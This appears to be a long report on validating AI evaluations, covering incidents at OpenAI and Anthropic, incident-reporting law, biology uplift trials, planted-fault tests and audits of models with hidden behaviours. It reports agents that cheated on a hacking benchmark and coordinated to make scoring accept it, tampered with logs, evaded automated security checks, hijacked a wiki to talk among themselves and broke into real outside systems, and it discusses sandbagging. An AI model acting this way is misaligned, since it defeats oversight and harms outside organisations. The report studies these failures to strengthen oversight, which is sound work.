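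The evaluation measured hacking ability, but its designers had not planned for what capable agents might do when they could not solve a task. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating in training.

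OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during these hacking tests. That rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company has also changed who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the next incident will be a better test of it.

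### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The Next Web reports that the investigators also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans.

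The investigators could say much less about OpenAI. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the company limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's own account of why people missed the signs, which matters at least as much for correcting evaluations.

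One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Neither the investigator nor OpenAI made the mistake of Dillon and Tinsley's subjects, who treated limited damage as reassuring.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

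Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The models therefore had not broken out of a sealed environment. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. Another took data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

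Anthropic's first search missed a group of runs, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

That result is fairly reassuring, but the reviewer was the same kind of system as the one under investigation. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the software-package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Claude could conceivably make the same mistake when reviewing.

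In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had mostly done what they were asked while misinformed about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

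The company had reported milder forms of this behaviour, but its pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It now has such a test, as well as a scenario based partly on the Hugging Face attack and tasks that a model can complete only by probing the limits of its environment. In the new hacking test, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

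The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network. Even so, an event outside the test exposed a false pass, and the developer changed the test within weeks. Loss data gave banks this kind of correction. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts.

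### Could anyone calculate a precursor estimate for AI?

Nuclear engineers have to calculate what might have happened next in an incident, but AI developers can restart a model from the middle of one and watch what it does. Anthropic did this many times for an incident in which one of its models had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. The model carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic learned, without waiting for another incident, that the model's apparent good judgement had made it look safer than it was.

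Developers can test the remaining barriers in the same way. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Figures like these belong in a precursor calculation, although three incidents are far too few for reliable rates. The nuclear industry has long argued about how much credit to give for recovery, and the same question applies here. Safeguards on released models are a good reason to expect fewer such events among customers, but they prevented nothing in the tests because the developers had switched them off.

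The later steps are hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the barriers between a stolen database and more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A nuclear analyst has such a list for the path from a stuck valve to a melted core, with failure records for most of the barriers. If one analyst gave each of the five incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and another gave each a one-in-a-million chance, their totals would be 0.5% and 0.0005%, and no available evidence would show which was closer to the truth.

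Useful precursors are even harder to find for biological weapons. An interrupted attempt to make one could be an excellent precursor, but such attempts are rare and police may keep the details secret. Requests blocked by an AI company's filter are much more common, but most come from people who could not or would not have gone further. Counting them might repeat the mistake BP made at its Texas City refinery, where it treated a low rate of personal injuries as evidence that the risk of a major accident was low.

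### Which events developers must report

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury;
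2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three headings require actual harm, so they exclude near misses. For example, a developer would not have to report the theft of even a very dangerous model's weights under the first heading until someone was hurt. The fourth heading, which concerns deception, can cover a near miss, but it does not apply if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

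A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, and more convincingly. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a sealed environment, not an attack on an outside company. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion, but doubted that it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

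That was in July. The later finding that agents tried to tamper with logs and evaded automated checks strengthens the case for deception. The state gave its view before that finding, so the question deserves another look, although the condition about catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer that reports an incident is not admitting wrongdoing. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on what counts as serious covered high-risk AI systems but not the most advanced general-purpose models, for which the Commission later published a separate reporting template.

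The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues gives developers two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that they must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research papers.

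These duties may not cover the break-in at another company, though it sounds like a serious cybersecurity breach. They begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was never released. That argument would not exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that played a smaller part, if it was already on sale in Europe.

A third case has tested the European rules. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with one another. After outside researchers discovered this, OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

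| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state; the deception clause is arguable | Five-day deadline for cyber breaches, but the main model was never on the market |
| Claude models break into outside systems in four incidents | Probably not reportable: no known injuries, and Anthropic found no concealment | Same gap for any model that was unreleased at the time |
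| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Not reportable, according to Mission Local | OpenAI filed a report, but no deadline clearly applies to misbehaviour without harm |

The definitions determine which events regulators can learn from. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the event as an incident, but California's first annual summary may leave it out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, counts near misses as incidents and found no agreed definition as of July that year. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, so all three states will have the same gap.

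California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer could describe a near miss in this summary, but the law does not require it.

### No-fault reporting and independent investigation

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also extend reporting to unreleased models and let regulators revise the list of reportable events as they learn. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

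The usual objections to mandatory reporting of near misses concern cost and trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena answer that most near misses can wait for a periodic report, and that the law can protect confidential details. They are more concerned that a company that must report whatever its risk assessments uncover may carry out fewer or weaker assessments. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose. A reporting duty therefore needs a minimum standard for risk assessments.

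Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on the aviation system. This would encourage engineers to report problems, but anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so if a report described thousands of agents attacking a well-known website, others in the industry could guess which company it came from. Removing the details that identify the company might also remove what other developers need to know.

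No-fault reporting could also protect a company that deserves to be punished. California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI break-in, and victims may want compensation. To avoid this problem, aviation limits the protection to inadvertent violations and excludes accidents. An AI version could protect the engineer who reports a message board in May while leaving the company liable for a break-in in July.

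For events that do cause harm, Barkett and colleagues point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings. The board cannot fine anyone, and American law keeps its reports out of damages suits, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The main practical obstacle to doing the same for AI is that most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. According to METR (2026), Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but these will check only whether developers followed their own procedures.

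Until such a body exists, outside investigators work on whatever terms the developer offers. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic redact any of the review or veto its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known about the review.

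## Controlled trials of whether test scores predict real effects

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without an AI model. It lets researchers check an evaluation without waiting for something to go wrong, as investigators of near misses must. These trials are more necessary for AI than for most technologies because nobody has a theory that connects a model's test score to its effects after release.

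### Crash tests and benchmarks

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, with crash tests for cars. Engineers know how speed, acceleration and a car's construction affect the result of a crash, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed. Evaluators lack comparable knowledge about AI models, so they cannot infer from one test how a model will behave in a slightly different situation.

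The researchers put 160 dangerous requests to 11 fairly small models, wording each request in 20 ways that meant the same thing. Changing a few characters could turn a refusal into an answer. The safety score varied with the wording by at least five percentage points for most models and by 20 for one.

This experiment is about refusals, so it does not show that tests of ability are equally fragile. Requiring a causal theory may also be too strict, since regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands if controlled trials show that they work. But a trial's result is reliable only for patients and doses like those in the trial, whereas a crash-test engineer can extrapolate to untested conditions.

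### What an evaluation can establish

In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that a capability evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task may succeed later with more training, better tools or a different prompt. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws when its evaluators first ran a hacking benchmark. With better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

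That example shows that one round of failure is weak evidence. Repeated failure by skilled and well-funded evaluators may still be useful evidence, and Barnett and Thiergart allow for this in the case of misuse. They say evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, for example because only the evaluators could retrain it. They consider current evaluations far from that standard.

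It is more pessimistic about models that act on their own against their developers' wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human had elicited, or deliberately fail a test. Forecasts are also doubtful, because a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the milder one that was supposed to give warning.

### The link that an uplift trial tests

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inferring a capability from a test score and then inferring real-world usefulness. The second inference can fail even when the first is sound. They cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a coding test.

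An uplift trial tests the second inference. Researchers assign people at random, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they can use the model. If a share p₁ succeeds with the model and a share p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀, and the risk ratio is p₁/p₀. Some studies report the odds ratio instead:

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The two ratios are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio is always larger when the model helps. Neither ratio measures whether someone would attempt an attack.

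### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

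Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Some results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

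The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

In an earlier and even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

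### The same generation of models on written questions

These modest results came from models that had done extremely well on tests. A co-author of the Cambridge trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asked them troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave that test and seven others to 57 novices. Some could use models of the same generation, and others had only the internet. On the virology test, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that the novices used them poorly. Almost 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models'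 safeguards.

| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory: protein production, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Too few people to estimate |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory: three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory: typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
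| Zhang and colleagues | Written and coding tasks, overall | About 5% | About 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

The figure of 4.16 in the last result is an odds ratio, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a ratio of about 3.4, which is still well above the laboratory estimate. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed, and because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants who did the long coding tasks.

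### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups of the Cambridge trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better models might not help novices much more.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that many had failed because they used materials or a method that could not have worked. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used workable materials and a workable method, so the success rate at the manual stage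 was up to 41%, not 21%. The people who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.

Much of the failure thus came from a step done on a computer, for which the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. A written test that included this step might have predicted the failure, so the problem may be the choice of questions in existing tests. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

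### Trials that stop at a written plan

A larger trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but involved no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for an attack with one of these weapons. Some used an unreleased model and others used an ordinary search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

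The experts rated the model's instruction expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, yet the study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Judging the danger by the quality of the model's answers would have meant rating the two about equally. Amazon's team then trained the model further and updated its filters, and a repeat of the trial found no uplift above the threshold.

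The study counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Scientists use strict rules like these to avoid reporting effects that aren't real. But here a finding of no effect counts in the model's favour, so the rules make it more likely that a model will pass despite providing real uplift.

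Some developers rely on much weaker trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, published in November, in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Those with Beam scored lower, but Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also shows only whether the new one adds to the existing danger, so the new one would look safe even if both helped novices a great deal.

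### Programmers who thought they were faster

In the best-known trial of this kind, run in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

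That slowdown did not recur in a larger trial that METR began in August 2025, in which ten returning developers were 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were 4% faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR regards even these figures as unreliable, because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. METR (2026) also notes that many developers run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a simple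 measure.

METR has therefore turned to weaker evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code Anthropic produces to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, but some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

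Biology trials may run into the same problem. In 2025, researchers could keep paid novices from using AI for eight weeks, though four of the 76 in the internet group admitted to occasional use. As AI becomes part of ordinary search and study, researchers will find it harder to assemble a group without it, and that group will be less like any real attacker.

### Who and what the trials leave out

The Cambridge participants were paid by the hour and could not study between sessions. A determined attacker could practise for a year, build special tools around a model and ask other people for help. The average result also hides how well the most skilful users did, and they are the main concern. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

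Trials with experts would be harder to run. The co-author writing for METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Such trials matter because a model that adds little to a novice's chances might still help a trained team avoid months of failed experiments.

The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete the work as one continuous project. Nobody can ethically ask them to produce or release a dangerous agent. Gupta and colleagues accept this limit, so their experts' estimates of mass casualties are judgements about plans that no one will carry out. An uplift trial is of little use for a model acting on its own, because there is no human user whose success it could measure.

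Controlled trials also lag behind model releases. Four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The METR post suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. That schedule would be reasonable if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, which a large developer can afford, and according to the post, finding skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money.

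### How far a trial can discredit an evaluation

A trial result that contradicts an evaluation is the closest substitute AI evaluators have for a trading loss. If an evaluation finds that a model can't help novices, but a trial then shows that novices do much better with it, evaluators learn that the evaluation was wrong without anyone being hurt.

A trial that finds no effect is much weaker evidence. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a weapon that could kill thousands, that change might matter a great deal. Experts would again have to judge how much. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

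So far, the laboratory evidence mainly suggests that a high score does not prove that novices can do the work. Treating it as proof exaggerates the danger. The trials have not yet found a laboratory danger that the written tests missed. They also could not easily show which tests are best, because the Cambridge participants switched freely between models. A better design would give separate groups models with different scores and measure whether the higher-scoring models helped more. This would require more participants, but much of a trial's cost is fixed.

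No mandate requires an uplift trial, although the European code lets developers choose one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that several key provisions of the EU's AI Act refer to benchmarks. A trial that found unexpected uplift should trigger the code's duty to update a risk report, because it would undermine the evaluation's external validity. But a developer that runs no trial won't produce that evidence. The METR post suggests that companies could pool money for trials or that government institutes could run them, which would take the decision away from the company whose evaluation might fail.

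## Held-out tests and planted faults

Held-out tests and planted faults are quicker ways to check an evaluation than uplift trials. A held-out test shows whether a model that scored well also does well on new questions, and planting a fault shows whether the evaluator finds it.

### New questions and seeded faults

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school problems that developers had used for years. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

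Detecting a gap of that size takes a fairly large test. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 old questions and 72% on 1,000 new ones, the gap is about four standard errors, far too large to be chance. With 100 questions in each set, the same gap is only 1.3 standard errors.

In a test for dangerous abilities, leaked questions usually make a model look more capable than it is, which leads to false alarms. A published test of safeguards can instead give a false pass, because a model trained to refuse the published requests may still answer new ones with the same purpose. A regulator therefore gains more from held-out tests of safeguards than from held-out tests of knowledge.

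Software engineers have planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones a program contains. Suppose someone puts 20 faults into a program, and a tester finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. The tester has found 60% of the planted faults. If the same share applies to the real faults, their total number N is

N ≈ 6 × 20/12 = 10,

so about four real faults remain. With only 20 planted faults, the estimate is rough. The tester's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real faults between about 7 and 17.

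The method assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Suppose a tester finds 60% of the planted faults and six real ones. If planted faults are twice as easy to find, the tester has found only 30% of the real ones, so there are 20 in total and 14 remain. The estimate is also misleading when the tester finds no real faults. The formula then gives zero, but if there were three real faults, a tester who finds 60% of faults would miss all three 6.4% of the time.

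### An online shop with 35 deliberate flaws

Most merchants that accept payment cards are never assessed on site, but they have to pass a remote security scan every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29 before passing.

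The researchers ordered scans from six services as ordinary customers. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and ordered another, until the shop passed. The experiment cost $1,198 in fees.

| Price of the service | On the council's approved list | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services, one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
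| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None of them noticed that it accepted login details over an unencrypted connection. Some services found other flaws and ignored them. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the industry's guidelines this should mean automatic failure, but only two failed the shop for it.

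After the Heartland breach, outsiders could not tell whether the standard, the assessor or a later lapse was to blame. In this test, the standard covered the flaws and the researchers had planted them just before the scan, so the scanners were at fault.

The results also show how the seeding estimate can go wrong. Of the eight flaws in the shop's own program code, the best service found two and the others found none. A service could therefore find most flaws elsewhere but miss all of those in the code, and a merchant couldn't see this from the average detection rate.

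The researchers then checked 1,203 live shopping sites for 17 flaws that they could detect without disturbing the sites. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of them, a figure that includes both serious and milder flaws. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on program code loaded from other companies, while 14% did not force an encrypted connection. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they could not confirm this.

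The PCI council approves scanning firms only after they pass a planted-fault test, so four of the six services had already passed one. The council told the researchers it keeps changing this test to stop firms from learning it. It sent the paper to the companies that run the test, and said it routinely warns or removes scanning firms after customer complaints. Rahaman and colleagues do not report that it removed any of the six. They withheld the firms' names, partly because some firms' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so merchants could not use the findings to choose a better scanner.

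### Mock bombs and diesel exhaust

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 attempts. No attacker had destroyed an airliner with a bomb carried through a checkpoint since the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the checkpoints in 2002, so a count of losses would have given the screeners a perfect record.

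John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in late 2015 that the auditors who carried out his office's covert tests had no special knowledge or training. The usual defence is that such testers know the system's weak points too well. John Pistole had called them "super terrorists" in 2013, when he ran the TSA.

The department replaced the TSA's acting head, ordered retraining for officers and changed screening procedures. The agency also stopped sending randomly chosen passengers through its faster lanes. When investigators repeated the tests in 2017, the failure rate was reportedly still about 80%. This was some improvement, though the two sets of tests may not have been equally hard.

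Screeners also face planted faults in their routine work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. An AI regulator could similarly slip doctored models into an evaluator's normal workload, so that the evaluator never knows which case is a test.

In the third precedent, the fault was real rather than planted. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work, expecting to show that diesels sold in America were clean. Both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the roads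 and the equipment could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year before admitting, in September 2015, that its software recognised the official test and cut emissions only during it. Soon afterwards it said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The extra pollution presumably damaged people's health throughout, but no doctor could have traced a patient's illness to a particular car model, so the loss data that existed in principle were useless for correcting the test.

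American regulators responded by testing cars under additional driving conditions that they would not describe to manufacturers. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a test on the road, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. European officials had been preparing that test since 2011 because earlier measurements had shown the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The scandal therefore probably sped up the reform rather than starting it.

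### Auditing models that hide something

AI researchers can plant a fault by training a model to behave badly, then ask someone else to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to one company's researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

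The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. In an earlier exercise with human auditors, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

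A clean audit at these detection rates should reassure a regulator only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model hides something, and that the auditor finds it with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

If d is 35.5%, the chance falls from 10% to 6.7%, and if d is 58%, it falls to 4.5%. Both values of d overstate how well a real auditor would do, because every model in the experiment had something to find and one right guess in ten counted as a success. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and can't give a regulator ten suspicions of which only one is right.

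Changing the audit method is more useful than repeating the audit, because some behaviours are easy to spot and others almost never come up in chat. The auditor discovered an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 run of 16, and in 15 of 16 with another tool. Five runs at 35.5% would find the behaviour 89% of the time only if each run were an independent attempt.

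The auditor's success also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who tested the tools only on the easy models would have been badly overconfident about them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence did not always help the auditor. The auditor never used one tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Another, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. A law that gives evaluators access to a model's internal workings may therefore achieve little unless someone also tests whether that access helps them find more.

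### Models that score badly on purpose

Those hidden behaviours were mostly bad habits. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, threatens capability evaluations more directly because it can let a dangerous model pass.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest in detecting sandbagging for the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, scoring below their ability on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting behaviors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

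The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The first result does not prove that the evaluators did worse than guessing, because coin tosses would get one or none right 19% of the time. Still, the exercise shows that experienced people can spend four weeks of working time on five models and flag the wrong ones as sandbaggers.

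| Exercise | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
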